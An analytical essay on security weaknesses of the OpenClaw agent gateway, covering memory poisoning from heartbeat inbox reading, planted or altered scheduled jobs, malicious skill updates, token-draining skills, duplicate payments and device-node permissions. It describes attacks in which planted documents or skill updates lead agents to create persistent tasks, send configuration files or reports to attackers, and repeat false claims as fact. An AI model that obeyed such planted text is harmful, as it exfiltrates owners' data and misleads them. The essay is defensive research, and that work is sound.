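Approvals and command lists apply to the agent's actions, but a heartbeat that only reads the inbox can still change what the agent tells the manager days later. Suppose an email arrives on Monday night with a new emergency number for the company that services the office boiler. The agent reads it during a heartbeat, finds nothing urgent and does not notify the manager. On Friday the heating fails, the manager asks the agent whom to call, and it gives her that number. The sender may be a fraudster or may have mistyped a digit, but she has little reason to doubt the answer because she never saw the email and the agent does not mention it.

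### From exposure to memory to behaviour

In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe how background reading changes later answers through a path from exposure to memory to behaviour. Exposure happens when the agent reads the text in the background. The text can then persist in two places.

The email stays in the session that the heartbeat shares with the manager's chat until the session resets or the gateway trims or condenses older material. Its contents can also be saved in a memory file on disk, which survives resets. The agent may write to this file because the user asks, or because OpenClaw prompts it to save anything lasting before summarizing a long conversation. If the office's session reset between Monday and Friday, the boiler number most likely reached the manager through a memory file.

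The source of a claim tends to get lost when an agent saves notes from its background reading. If the manager had asked the agent on Friday to look the number up, it would probably have named the page where it found it, and she could have judged that page herself. But a note saved on Monday may contain only the number, and by Friday the model treats it as prior knowledge. Zhang and colleagues call this effect source laundering and compare it to a well-studied failure of human memory, in which people remember a claim but forget that it came from someone unreliable.

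The boiler email contains no instructions, so it is not a prompt injection. It succeeds if the model treats its claims as true, and the manager wants the agent to use facts from the mail. Wang and colleagues treat memory poisoning as a separate threat from attacks that redirect the agent's goal, although the two overlap when someone plants a standing rule in memory.

Filters that look for hostile instructions are little help against plain false statements. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested a memory system with a filter that caught 83% of prompt injections but none of 360 false statements. One was that the user had 15 Spotify playlists, when she had 20. Nothing in the wording could have revealed the error, so a filter would have needed the correct number to catch it.

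### An experiment with false posts

Zhang and colleagues tested the path on a private copy of Moltbook, a discussion site whose users are mostly AI agents, so that false posts wouldn't reach other people's agents and the researchers could control everything the test agents read. The five test agents ran the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026 with Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model. They differed only in persona, a short description of the agent's character. The sceptical persona, for example, describes an agent that asks for sources and questions popular opinions.

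The researchers wrote nine scenarios in three domains. In the software scenarios, posts recommended a version of a real package that had a known security flaw. The financial posts favoured the riskier of two invented cryptocurrency services, and the academic posts cited papers that do not exist. After reading a post during a heartbeat, the agent received an ordinary question, such as which version to install. Haiku 4.5 also judged whether the answer followed the false post, and the researchers checked a sample of its verdicts by hand.

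In the first experiment, the question came immediately, in the same session. Moltbook is divided into topic communities, each with its own owner and moderators. The table gives the results when the community's owner or a moderator had written the post and every comment agreed with it.

| Persona | Misled, no web search | Misled, web search available |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 61% | 61% |
| Cheerful | 58% | 53% |
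| Curious | 50% | 50% |
| Wise | 50% | 47% |
| Sceptical | 17% | 11% |

Agreement in the comments mattered more than the author's rank. When at least one comment expressed doubt, the misleading rate fell sharply, even if a moderator had written the post. This is a problem for sites like Moltbook, because an attacker can open several accounts more easily than become a moderator. The implications for offices are less clear, because emails don't usually come with approving comments. Several messages from different addresses might have a similar effect, and a message that seems to come from a colleague carries some authority. Zhang and colleagues rate email as easier for the user to notice than social posts but potentially more harmful, though these ratings are their own worst-case judgements and they did not test email.

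Web search made little difference here, partly because the agent could decide whether to use it. For the bold persona, the misleading rate on financial questions rose from 67% to 92% when search was available. The percentages suggest 12 runs each with and without search, so the rise would be from eight misled runs to eleven, which could easily be chance.

The second experiment tested whether a false claim could survive into a new session. After the heartbeat, the agent did some unrelated tasks, and the user then asked it to save what it had learned, in one of four wordings, or did not ask at all. The researchers put the question to the agent in a fresh session. A third experiment repeated this with a feed of 20 posts, of which only one was false. The results without web search were:

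| Request to save | One post: saved | One post: later misled | One in 20: saved | One in 20: later misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| Polite request | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| Direct instruction | 64% | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| Request to review the session and update the memory file | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

With web search, the highest rates of misled answers fell from 76% to 42% for a single post, and from 18% to 11% for one post in 20. In the single-post experiment, search helped most with the financial questions, where the rate after the most explicit request fell from 73% to 20%. This is odd because the services were invented, so no web page could have described their flaws. Perhaps finding nothing made the agent more cautious. Search helped less with software, where the agent still recommended the flawed version in 60% of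 runs, even though public security notices described the problem.

The row with no request is also a control. When the agent had saved nothing, it never gave the bad answer in the new session. The errors in the other rows therefore come from the saved notes, not from a preference the model already had for those versions or services.

The percentages are consistent with 45 runs per row, one for each combination of scenario and persona. If so, the four rows with a save request contain 100 saved claims in the single-post experiment, and 72 of those runs later gave a misled answer. In the larger feed, the agent saved 31 claims and gave 18 misled answers. The extra posts cut the number of saved claims by about two thirds, but a saved claim's chance of misleading the agent fell only from 72% to 58%. A busy feed therefore protects the agent mostly by making it less likely to save the claim. The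 counts are small, and the 18% peak is compatible with a true rate between about 9% and 31%.

The agents in the third experiment also used OpenClaw's context pruning, which removes old tool results from what the model sees. Pruning is meant to make later requests cheaper, and the full history stays on disk. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an owner should not rely on pruning for security, which seems right given that some false claims still got through.

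All the agents used one small model, and the judge used the same model, so it may share their blind spots. The false posts were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could adapt them to the agent. Nobody appears to have independently replicated the experiment with another model or a later OpenClaw version. The experiment is good evidence that false posts read in the background can affect later answers, but its percentages are a poor guide to how often a current installation would be misled.

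### How much the shared session explains

Zhang and colleagues consider the flaw architectural. They argue that as long as the heartbeat reads untrusted material in the user's session, "silent memory pollution follows from the design itself." This is convincing for the session, because if the boiler email and the manager's question are in the same record, the model receives both, and nothing reliably makes it ignore one of them.

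The shared session is a less convincing explanation for the memory files. It made the false memory possible, but the user's request to save caused it. Without that request, the agents in the experiment read the same false posts in the same shared session and saved nothing.

The zero result also has limits. OpenClaw could already save memories automatically before condensing a long conversation. Zhang and colleagues reproduce the prompt for this save but do not separately report how the save handles a false claim or how often it ran in their tests. A short test session might never trigger it, but a gateway that runs for months probably will. If the save records a false claim, OpenClaw's later sweep of the daily notes could carry that claim into long-term memory without anyone asking.

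OpenClaw has changed heartbeat sessions several times since January. The first change followed a problem report of 16 February 2026. According to the code change, *fix(heartbeat): prune transcript for HEARTBEAT_OK turns*, the gateway records the transcript's length before each heartbeat and cuts the file back to that length if the agent has nothing to report. This would remove the boiler email after a quiet night. If the same heartbeat also found an urgent message and sent an alert, the gateway would not cut the transcript, and the boiler email would stay. Cutting the transcript also does not remove anything the agent wrote to a memory file during the heartbeat. In October, OpenClaw still warned that quiet heartbeats could remain in the transcript, so an owner cannot assume that the text is gone.

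On 14 March, OpenClaw added an option to run each heartbeat in a fresh session. The developers gave lower cost as the benefit and did not mention false memories. In October the option was still off by default.

In its October documentation, OpenClaw advises owners to review inboxes in a separate job, so the default heartbeat in a new, uncustomized installation may also read almost nothing from strangers. But the sample checklist on the same page begins with a quick scan of the inboxes for anything urgent, which is roughly what the office's heartbeat does.

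The same documentation describes a feature with the opposite effect. When a heartbeat produces a meaningful result but no message to the user, OpenClaw keeps a short version of the result and shows it to the model at the user's next turn. This helps when the agent notices that a parcel will be late and the manager later asks about it. It also means that the gateway deliberately passes the model background information that the manager has not seen.

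This evidence supports a narrower version of Zhang and colleagues' claim. The default they criticized was still in place in October, but an owner can change it with one setting.

### What still gets out of an isolated run

If the office turns on fresh sessions for heartbeats, the boiler email no longer enters the record of the manager's chat. That should remove the carry-over in the first experiment. It should also prevent most of the saving in the second, because a request to save the important parts of today's session would no longer cover the heartbeat. Zhang and colleagues suggest isolation as a remedy but did not test it, so these predictions are inferences from how sessions work. Isolation also removes some continuity, since a heartbeat without access to the chat may alert the manager again to a message she has already answered.

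A fresh session still has several connections to the rest of the system. An isolated run may read the same memory files as the manager's chat, and if it has a tool for editing files, it can write to them as well. During a heartbeat the agent can also replace the checklist for future heartbeats, so text can pass from one isolated heartbeat to the next even without a shared session. (Hostile changes to the job itself are a separate problem.)

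Background jobs also pass their results into conversations. If the office's news summary includes a false story, the conversation that receives the summary will contain that story in the agent's own words, perhaps without the name of the website it came from.

The gateway also places notices about isolated jobs in the main session to inform the agent of what has happened elsewhere. CIRCL's *GHSA-57R2-H2WJ-G887* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a fault in this mechanism that became known in April 2026. When a webhook (a request from an outside web service) started an isolated run, the run's output could appear in the main session as a trusted system notice. Text that an outsider might have influenced then reached the model in the same form as the gateway's own announcements.

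OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.4.20 by keeping the untrusted label on the output as it moves between sessions. All earlier versions were affected. The fault did not bypass the gateway's login, the job's tool limits or the sandbox, and the advisory rates it low severity. GitLab's *GHSA-57r2-h2wj-g887* (2026) gives it a medium score of 5.3 out of 10 under an older version of the scoring system.

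The low rating makes sense if the concern is stolen access. It is less reassuring if the concern is what the agent treats as true, because the label may have been the only sign that the text should be doubted. The corrected version still delivers the text, but the gateway no longer marks it as trusted.

OpenClaw had several faults of this kind that month. GitLab's *GHSA-jf56-mccx-5f3f* (2026) reports that the contents of authenticated requests to wake the agent entered the session as trusted notices. GitLab's *GHSA-7g8c-cfr3-vqqr* (2026) reports that outside input to other event-triggered runs could enter the same way. CIRCL's *GHSA-G2HM-779G-VM32* (2026) concerns a check that should have lowered a heartbeat's privileges when an untrusted webhook woke it. The check missed those events, so the run kept privileges close to the owner's until version 2026.4.14. So many similar mistakes suggest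 that each part of the program had to pass on the label separately, and that some parts failed to do so. Isolation still helps, but how much depends on every route back into the main session.

### Labels that record where a memory came from

Another remedy is to record the source of each memory. If the note with the boiler number were labeled as coming from an unexpected email, the agent could treat it with caution and the manager could check it.

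Tracking the source of a note is hard because the agent usually writes the note itself, so a "written by the agent" label would be correct but wouldn't show where the information came from. If the agent got a number from an email, the system has to keep a record of that even after the agent has reworded it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what influences an agent, points to research showing that untrusted text can still have an effect when none of its original wording remains, so searching memory for copied sentences would miss it. *Ground Truth First* (2026) summarizes a separate survey, which concludes that the system must record the source when it stores the memory and cannot rely on defences added at retrieval.

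Cryptographic signatures do not solve this problem either. As *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out, a signature proves that an authorized part of the system wrote an entry, but the entry may still be false. Judging a memory by how credible it sounds is also risky. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports that confident-sounding false text earned high trust scores. Its proposed rule is

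trust = min(trust in the source, trust in the content),

so that good writing cannot lift a claim above the level of its source. The limit stays with the claim when a trusted program passes it on, which in the office would include the agent's own summary of an email.

Some tests of source labels are encouraging. In *Forget to Improve* (2026), small models followed planted memories about 80% of the time when the memory system ignored the source, and never when it took the source into account. When the attacker could forge the source, the rate rose only to 30%, even with fifteen planted entries. Labels can also help repair a poisoned memory. *memorywire* (2026) compares seven repair methods, scoring each from 0 to 1 on removing false entries, keeping useful ones and preventing the false ones from coming back. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64. Filters that looked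 only at the content scored 0.036, hardly better than doing nothing.

Karunanidhi found a serious drawback. The test used Aegis, a memory system from Karunanidhi's own company, and a standard set of questions about long chat histories. Adding false statements that made up 1.2% of the memory reduced correct answers from 85% to 30%. Aegis was supposed to resist this by preferring trusted entries. It ranks memories by a weighted sum, which in simplified form is

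score = a × similarity + b × trust,

where similarity measures how closely an entry matches the question, and a and b are fixed weights. An untrusted entry outranks a trusted one if its lead in similarity is greater than b/a times the difference in trust. With the weights that Aegis shipped with, the necessary lead was 0.175. The false statements gained 0.32 just by being worded like the questions, so the defence had no measurable effect.

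Karunanidhi then increased the weight on trust. An untrusted entry now lost 0.245 points, while a perfect match with the question was worth only 0.45, so an untrusted entry needed a lead of more than half the similarity scale to outrank a trusted one. Accuracy rose from 32% to 70% when the correct answers came from trusted sources, even if most of the untrusted entries were harmless. When the correct answers came from untrusted sources, accuracy fell to 4%, and the system retrieved no correct entry for any of the 120 questions.

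The office's inbox looks more like the bad case. Most of the information the heartbeat collects there comes from customers and suppliers. The gateway has no particular basis for marking them as trusted, but most of this information is true. A rule strict enough to keep out the false boiler number might also keep out the real one. Karunanidhi suggested reserving a limited number of places for untrusted entries instead of lowering their scores, but had not built such a system.

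These results do not apply directly to OpenClaw, which loads its main memory files in full at the start of a session, without ranking. There, a label would help only if the model took it into account or a person read it. The sceptical persona's low error rate suggests that a model may consider sources when instructed to, at least while the source is still visible. For the boiler number, the agent might only need to note that it came from an email on Monday night and that nobody has confirmed it. The manager could then check it against an old invoice before calling.

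## Stored jobs that are planted, altered or repeated

The false boiler number has no effect until the manager asks for it. If the same email had led the agent to create a daily scheduled job, the gateway would run it whether or not anyone asked. The job would persist after the conversation ended and after a restart. It would also remain after the office deleted the email and blocked its sender, because neither step changes the job list.

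### A foothold on a timer

Attackers used operating-system schedulers in this way long before AI agents existed. MITRE's *Scheduled Task/Job* (2017), an entry in the public ATT&CK catalogue of attack methods, describes the practice on Windows, macOS, Linux and other platforms. An attacker who has got into a computer adds a task that starts malicious code at boot or at set times. This gives the attacker persistence, meaning access that continues after a reboot. The task may also run under a more powerful account than the one the attacker first took over. Among other measures, MITRE recommends allowing only administrators to create tasks on remote machines and restricting access to the files involved. To detect the attack, it advises looking for a new or changed task followed by an unusual program, user or interval.

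Much of this carries over to agents, but an agent job stores a written instruction, whereas an operating-system task names a program that a security tool can compare with known malware. The instruction might be to check the servers each morning and send the report to a certain address. The same gateway starts good and bad jobs, so an unusual program may never appear, and a malicious instruction may look ordinary apart from the address. Written instructions are less dependable for the attacker than programs, though, because the model may refuse or misread them, and they may stop working when the provider changes the model.

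An attacker can also use both kinds of scheduling together. In Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?*, security researchers planted instructions in a document that an OpenClaw agent read while working. The agent connected a chat account that the researchers controlled, and they used it to make the agent create an ordinary Windows scheduled task. Every two minutes, the task rewrote the file that describes the agent's persona so that the agent kept fetching new instructions from the researchers' server. The researchers kept control after the chat account was removed, and clearing OpenClaw's job list would not have stopped them because the task belonged to Windows. The demonstration is evidence that such a foothold is possible, but Zenity Labs published no success rates, so it doesn't show how often the original document would work.

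### A new job from an old email

A stranger normally can't tell the agent to change the office's jobs. As of October 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Manage automations*, only an explicitly listed owner or a logged-in administrator can have the agent manage every job on the gateway. Each operation uses a permission that works once and expires after 60 seconds. These checks verify who made the request, but not where its details came from.

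*Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) works through an example based on OpenClaw's code from April. An email recommends a daily health check for the computer and gives a web address where the reports should be sent. The agent saves a note about it. Days later, the owner asks the agent to set up the health check from the email, and the agent creates a job that sends its reports to the attacker's address.

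They gave the note and the request to a leading reasoning model, which they do not name, together with OpenClaw's standard warning about untrusted content. The model produced a valid job with the attacker's address in 19 of 20 trials. In a two-stage version it did so in 7 of 10, which is compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%. The trials ended at the tool call, so no job ran. They ran no trials without the warning, so it may have helped a little or not at all.

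The model did only what the owner asked, since she referred to the email and the email contained the address, so a more obedient model would not solve the problem. The owner wanted a health check and did not know about the address. She could object if the agent named the destination before creating the job. OpenClaw describes a confirmation step for routines that the agent proposes, but an owner who asks for a job directly may not get one.

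Maloyan and Namiot propose a check outside the model. The gateway would keep track of the source of everything the model had seen in the session, and it would allow an action with lasting or outside effects only if

every contributing source is trusted, or the owner has approved this exact action.

The approval would come from a separate device, cover the exact destination and work only once. In tests with stand-ins for OpenClaw's scheduler, a partial version blocked the health-check job and allowed one that came only from the owner's words. Nobody has tried the design in a live installation. In the office it might interrupt people constantly, because the session that the heartbeat shares with the manager nearly always contains some customer's email, which would give almost every later action there an untrusted source.

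OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* (October 2026) recommends a simpler measure, which is to deny the scheduling tool to any agent that handles untrusted content. The office would then need a second agent, or the technician at the command line, to create jobs, and the inbox agent would no longer offer to turn repeated requests into routines. The protection seems worth the inconvenience, but it would not have stopped the attack by Zenity Labs, in which the agent created the task directly in Windows.

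### Editing a job that already exists

An altered job is harder to spot than a new one. For example, a backup check can keep its name, scheduled time and place in the list while its instruction changes. It may also keep permissions the owner granted for the original task.

In February 2026, codereclaimers' *Running OpenClaw* noted that OpenClaw stored jobs in a plain file, which owners could edit by hand if the agent struggled to create a job correctly. Any program with access to the file could presumably edit it too. By October, OpenClaw had moved jobs to a database and told owners to change them through its command line or the gateway. When an administrator manages jobs through the agent, the gateway logs each request and whether it succeeded. This makes changes easier to trace, but a program running under the gateway's account could probably alter the database directly, so MITRE's advice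 about file access still applies.

The heartbeat's checklist is an ordinary text file, so anyone who can edit it can change what the heartbeat does without altering the stored job. A review of the job list would not reveal the change.

### Instructions that change on someone else's website

If a scheduled job fetches its instructions from elsewhere, those instructions can change while the job and the checklist stay the same. Moltbook, the discussion site for agents, worked this way in January 2026. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, quotes the site's installation file, which had agents add a recurring task to their heartbeat checklists. If at least four hours had passed since the last check, the agent would fetch a file from Moltbook and follow it. Willison, a software developer who had not dared to install OpenClaw himself, pointed out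 that the agents' safety depended on the site's owner staying honest and the site staying secure.

Moltbook's front page listed 32,912 agents at the time. Some had probably stopped running or never added the task, but a single edit to the instruction file could still have reached thousands of agents within hours. An unsigned page on the website aihackers cites a report by the security company Wiz that Moltbook had exposed private messages and access tokens. The reported leak gives a concrete reason to worry about the site's security, but it does not show that anyone could change the instruction file.

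Terra Security's *We Asked OpenClaw How to Hack It. It Gave Us the Blueprint* describes a less obvious version. The researchers wrote a skill, which is an add-on made of written instructions and optional scripts. The skill was harmless when installed, but it had the user add a line to the heartbeat checklist that pointed to a maintenance routine, which included applying the publisher's updates. A later update contained an instruction to send OpenClaw's configuration file to an outside address, and the agent treated it as part of the routine. OpenClaw labels text from websites and emails as untrusted, but it did not label files in the agent's workspace, so the hostile text arrived without a warning.

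OpenClaw did not accept this as a vulnerability. According to Terra Security, it argued that a user who points the heartbeat at someone else's routine has chosen to trust that person. Terra Security countered that the user approved the text as it stood at installation, not the publisher's later additions. OpenClaw's view matches how people treat automatic software updates, which can also turn hostile. But a user who adds one line to a checklist may not realize that she is subscribing to future instructions. OpenClaw also conceded that scanners built to find malicious code have more trouble with ordinary prose.

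For both cases, aihackers recommends either keeping the instructions at one version, or comparing the file's hash (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does) before each run and, if it has changed, holding the run until a person has read the changes. The recommendation is sound, even though the source is weak. The drawback is that somebody has to read the updates, because a changed hash doesn't show whether the new text is harmful.

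### Late runs and double payments

Jobs can also cause trouble without an attacker. In October, OpenClaw ran missed jobs late by default. If a power cut stopped the gateway from 01:00 to 15:00, a backup check due at 02:00 would run that afternoon and still be useful, but a reminder to unlock the door for a morning delivery would come too late. The owner can have OpenClaw skip missed runs of repeating jobs, but missed one-time jobs run late regardless of this setting.

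An interrupted run is more awkward because part of its work may already be done. Suppose the manager has a one-time job for Friday at 17:00 that pays a supplier through a banking tool and then sends the supplier a message. The gateway crashes during the run. Under the recovery rules that OpenClaw published in October, the outcome after a restart depends on when the crash happened:

| Time of the crash | After the restart | Payments | Messages |
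|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bank receives the request | The job runs again | One | One |
| After the bank accepts it, before the gateway records an attempt to send the message | The job runs again | Possibly two | One |
| After the gateway records that attempt, before the run has a final result | The job stays disabled, with delivery "unknown" | One | One or none |
| After the gateway saves the run's final result | The gateway keeps the result and does not rerun the job | One | One |

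The double payment happens because OpenClaw's safeguard covers only messages. The gateway records an attempt before it sends a scheduled message, and it does not automatically rerun a one-time job that has this record. If the job is interrupted after the bank accepts the payment but before the gateway reaches the message, no record exists and the whole job starts again. OpenClaw warns that the safeguard does not ensure that commands, scripts or other tools take effect exactly once.

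A scheduler alone can't ensure that a payment is made exactly once. If the connection fails after the gateway sends a payment request but before it gets a reply, the gateway can't tell whether the bank received the request. It risks paying twice if it retries and not paying at all if it gives up. When OpenClaw can't tell whether a message was delivered, it gives up on it and leaves it for a person to check, which is sensible because a person can ask the supplier whether the payment arrived.

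The usual way to prevent duplicate payments is to include an identifier in each request, so that the bank ignores a second request with the same identifier. When an agent makes the payment, the identifier should come from the invoice or the stored job. If the model generates it during the run, a second run may generate a different one, and the bank will pay again.

A job can also pay twice without a crash. OpenClaw retries one-time jobs after temporary errors, such as a network failure or an overloaded model provider. If the model provider fails just after the bank accepts a payment, the run may count as an error, and the retry could pay again.

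### Jobs that outlive their use

One-time jobs normally disappear after they succeed, but a repeating job can continue long after it is needed. For example, a manager might schedule a weekly reminder to a customer about an unpaid bill. If the stored instruction does not include checking for payment, the job can run without error and still send reminders after the customer has paid.

Unneeded runs also cost money. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Feng and Wang, 2026) cites reports from OpenClaw users of badly configured automations consuming 5.7 million tokens overnight, with no attacker involved. Even ordinary heartbeats would use about 2.4 million tokens over a 12-hour night, assuming 24 heartbeats at OpenClaw's July figure of around 100,000 tokens each with the full conversation history.

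Their own experiment, published in March, measured deliberate waste. They replaced a skill that fetches the latest BBC headline with a malicious version, which put the agent through rounds of pointless verification before it returned the headline. The agent ran on a February version of OpenClaw with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They tried three settings, each more demanding than the one before:

| Skill | Tokens used | Reported increase | Headline returned |
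|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 28,000 | none | Yes |
| Malicious, low setting | 125,000 | about 6 times | Yes |
| Malicious, middle setting | 190,000 | about 7 times | Yes |
| Malicious, high setting | 249,000 | about 9 times | No |

The counts for the low setting give an increase of about 4.5 times, so the figure of six is doubtful. At the middle setting, the agent wrote a short program to do the tedious part, which saved tokens. At the high setting, it decided the verification was faulty and spent more than 11 minutes in total, much of it trying other ways to get the headline. A failed attack can therefore use more resources than a successful one. Dong and colleagues tested one model with one question and reported a single figure for each setting, so the exact multiples deserve little weight.

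They did not measure the skill in scheduled runs, where they expect the waste to be hardest to see. If all 48 daily heartbeats used it at the middle setting, they would consume about 7.8 million extra tokens a day. A spending cap would work better than OpenClaw's practice of disabling a job after repeated errors, which would not help here because every run ends with the correct headline.

### What a confirmation settles

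When a user agrees to a routine that the agent has proposed, OpenClaw creates the job already enabled. According to OpenClaw, creating it disabled until a further approval would look more cautious but be less safe. The scheduler monitors enabled jobs, reports their failures and turns them off after repeated errors. Nothing monitors disabled jobs, and the default list hides them, so if the further approval never came, the job would never run and nobody would find out why.

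This argument is persuasive for the backup check, because an office that wrongly believes it has a nightly check is worse off than one that gets an error message every morning. The user has also already agreed once, and showing her the same sentence again would probably add little.

The argument is weaker for jobs that can do harm. OpenClaw's scheduler doesn't supervise disabled jobs, but the developers could add a reminder or an expiry date for jobs that await approval. The existing supervision looks for errors, so it would miss a health check that runs without error but sends its report to an attacker every morning. If a job that pays suppliers never runs, the payment is late, which is usually easier to fix than a payment to the wrong account.

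Because the agent tests the new job immediately, OpenClaw claims that "what you approve is exactly what the schedule will produce." This is true of a fixed command whose inputs never change. For an agent job, the user has approved a schedule and a task and has seen one result. The next run may read different emails, a revised web page or an altered memory file, and the provider may have replaced the model. The user's confirmation is good evidence that she wanted the job when she created it, but weak evidence of what the job will do in three months, and it does not show who supplied an address that she never noticed.

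The test can cause harm because it is a real run, and the scheduled run still happens. If the manager agrees on Wednesday to a routine that pays a supplier every Friday, the test may pay the supplier that day and the scheduled run may pay again on Friday. For a job like this, it would be safer to test with the bank's practice account, if it has one, or to have the routine prepare the payment for her to send.

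## Device nodes and the gateway that commands them

A payment job needs only the gateway and a bank, but a job that reads the phone's location or runs a program on the build server also needs that device to accept a command from the gateway. In October 2026, OpenClaw required several conditions to be met before a device would run a command, and the gateway itself checked most of them.

### What has to be true before a node obeys

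Suppose the manager has left her Android phone somewhere and asks the agent to find it. The agent calls the command `location.get`. According to OpenClaw's *Node command policy* (October 2026), the phone reports its position only if five conditions hold:

1. The phone is paired, so the gateway recognizes it when it connects.
2. The phone declared `location.get` when it connected. A node leaves out commands that its app lacks or that its owner has switched off.
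3. The command is in the approved set that the gateway stores for this phone.
4. The gateway's policy allows the command. The policy starts from a list of defaults for each platform, and the owner can add commands to it or block them.
5. The phone itself agrees. Android must have given the app permission to read the location. On a computer, the node also applies its own approval settings to shell commands.

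If an update gives the phone's app new abilities, the gateway continues to accept the old commands but holds the new ones until someone approves them. An add-on that supplies a command can attach one more rule, which the gateway applies just before forwarding the command.

The gateway's policy checks only command names. According to OpenClaw's *Security* in July 2026, an owner can block `system.run`, which runs a program on a node, but cannot use the policy to block deletions while allowing directory listings, because the shell command is passed as an argument to `system.run`. The node's own approval list can make that distinction, but by default it allows every command without asking for approval.

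### What the defaults allow

Under OpenClaw's October defaults, the policy already allows some commands, but the owner has to enable more sensitive ones by name, and these then stay enabled.

| Kind of access | Allowed by default | Needs an explicit opt-in |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Reading it | None |
| Camera | Listing the cameras | Taking photos or video, moving a camera |
| Stored photos | Reading the latest ones | None |
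| Calls and texts | Searching the call log (Android) | Searching and sending SMS |
| Notifications | Showing one; reading and acting on them (Android) | None |
| Contacts, calendar, reminders | Reading or searching them | Adding entries |
| Movement and health | Steps and physical activity | Health summary |
| Screen | Operating it (Android and desktop computers) | Recording it |

Some defaults apply only to certain platforms. For example, the default list for Linux contains only notifications and computer control, so the build server can't report its location.

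Most commands that read something are in the first group, and most that create something are in the second, but the division has gaps. New text messages normally appear on an Android phone as notifications, so an agent that can list notifications can read many incoming texts, including login codes, even if the owner never enabled SMS search. An agent that can operate the phone's screen could presumably open the messaging app and send a text without using `sms.send`.

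On desktop computers, shell commands become available when an operator approves a node that declares them, with no further opt-in. The same rule covers single screenshots and a live view of the desktop, and desktop sharing is on by default. So although recording the laptop's screen needs an opt-in, watching it live may need only the approval the technician gave when she set up the laptop. She can still block the live view by adding its command to the gateway's list of denied commands, which overrides every other setting.

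Under the defaults, the agent can use a command only if the policy allows it and the node offers it. OpenClaw's policy allows a Mac to share contacts, calendar entries and recent photos, for instance, but the October version of the Mac app did not offer the commands for this. If a later version does, the policy will not stop the agent from reading that data. The owner would then rely on the request to approve the wider set of commands, which she might accept without reading closely.

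The ceiling matters most for computer control. `computer.act` lets the agent operate a desktop as a person would, and is among the defaults for Mac, Windows and Linux. A node offers it only while someone has enabled computer control on that machine. On Android, a similar switch called Accessibility Control governs the commands that read and operate the phone's screen.

Once the switch is on, the gateway's policy can do little to limit what the agent does with the desktop, because the gateway receives the same command name whether a click opens a menu or confirms a transfer. If the manager is signed in to the bank in a browser on the laptop, the agent can use the bank's website as her. She could prevent the night jobs from controlling the desktop by turning the switch on for just one task, but she would have to remember to turn it off afterwards.

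### Approving a device and approving its commands

OpenClaw's *Node pairing* (early November 2026) separates approving a device, which lets it connect to the gateway, from approving its commands, which lets the agent use them. A technician may be sure that the machine asking to connect is the build server but undecided about letting the agent run programs on it. Before version 2026.3.31, approving the device was enough to expose its commands.

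A request to approve a device expires after five minutes. A request to approve commands stays open until someone answers it or the node no longer needs it, and grants nothing in the meantime. OpenClaw can approve devices automatically, and in some cases it also approves the first set of commands.

| Route | When it applies | Device | First set of commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | When no automatic route applies | A person approves | A person approves |
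| Listed network addresses | Only if the owner lists them | Automatic | A person approves |
| SSH check | On by default | Automatic | Automatic |
| Connection from the gateway's own machine | On by default | Automatic | Automatic, except for browsers |
| Setup link | When an administrator creates one | Automatic | Automatic |

A network address shows only where a device is connected. If the office lists its whole Wi-Fi range, a visitor could pair a laptop, but the gateway would not use any of the laptop's commands until someone approved them. A hurried technician might approve them if the laptop were named "build-server-2." A rogue node is dangerous mainly because the agent reads its answers.

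The SSH check provides much better evidence. The gateway logs in to the new machine over SSH, the standard tool for remote command-line access, and gets the node software's identity. It approves the device only if its key exactly matches the one in the request. This works only if the gateway's account can already log in without a person typing a password, so an agent with an unrestricted shell on the gateway could have reached the machine anyway. But if the agent's commands normally run in a sandbox, the new node may give it a way to run programs outside the sandbox.

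OpenClaw argues that a matching key, like a person's approval, indicates that the node runs under the operator's account on a machine the operator owns. The key is good evidence of ownership, but it can't show what the owner wanted. The technician may have installed the node software only to receive notices, but the automatic approval would still include shell commands if the node declared them. She can avoid this by restricting the node's own approvals before connecting it, as OpenClaw advises for setup links.

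OpenClaw's October documentation describes automatic approval of only the device for connections from the gateway's own machine. The November documentation adds automatic approval of the device's first set of commands. OpenClaw also treats a connection through an SSH tunnel as local, reasoning that anyone with SSH access could already read the gateway's token. That reasoning fails for an SSH key that permits tunnels but no command line, and on a Mac that several people use, so OpenClaw lets owners turn local approval off.

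With every automatic route, a person must approve any commands added later. A setup link works once and expires after ten minutes, but the device it admits stays paired until someone removes it.

### Compromise in both directions

An attacker who gains administrator access to the office's gateway can command all four nodes without deceiving the model. OpenClaw treats the gateway and its nodes as one trust domain, so it treats a command from an authenticated caller as the operator's own. The attacker could run any program on the build server that the node's account can run. They could do the same on the laptop and might also watch its screen. The heating-and-lock computer would accept instructions for its control program.

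An attacker who hijacked the gateway would get the phone's location, call log and recent photos, as far as the phone's own permissions allow. The attacker could also enable the camera in the gateway's policy and approve the wider set of commands, since the gateway holds both settings. Android would still block the camera if the manager had never given the app permission to use it. Only the controls on the device itself still work after the gateway is hijacked, so the permissive default for shell commands on nodes is more serious than it looks when the gateway is secure.

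A stolen credential can be enough to take control of the gateway. In July 2026, the gateway's shared token gave full operator access through its web interface, even when a request specified narrower permissions. If the technician copies that token into a small reporting script, the script gets much more access than it needs. Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model MAESTRO Framework Analysis* found that OpenClaw stored pairing credentials and other secrets in unencrypted files. By November, the pairing records had moved to a database, which OpenClaw told owners to treat as sensitive. If the office's nightly backup includes the gateway's settings and credentials, anyone who breaks into the build server may be able to read them and log in.

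Without such a credential, an attacker on the build server has a harder task, because nodes receive commands but cannot send them to one another. The attacker has to influence the agent through something it reads, most simply log lines or file names. If the owner has installed OpenClaw's file-transfer add-on, the agent can also fetch whole files. On the phone, a stranger's text message among the notifications is enough.

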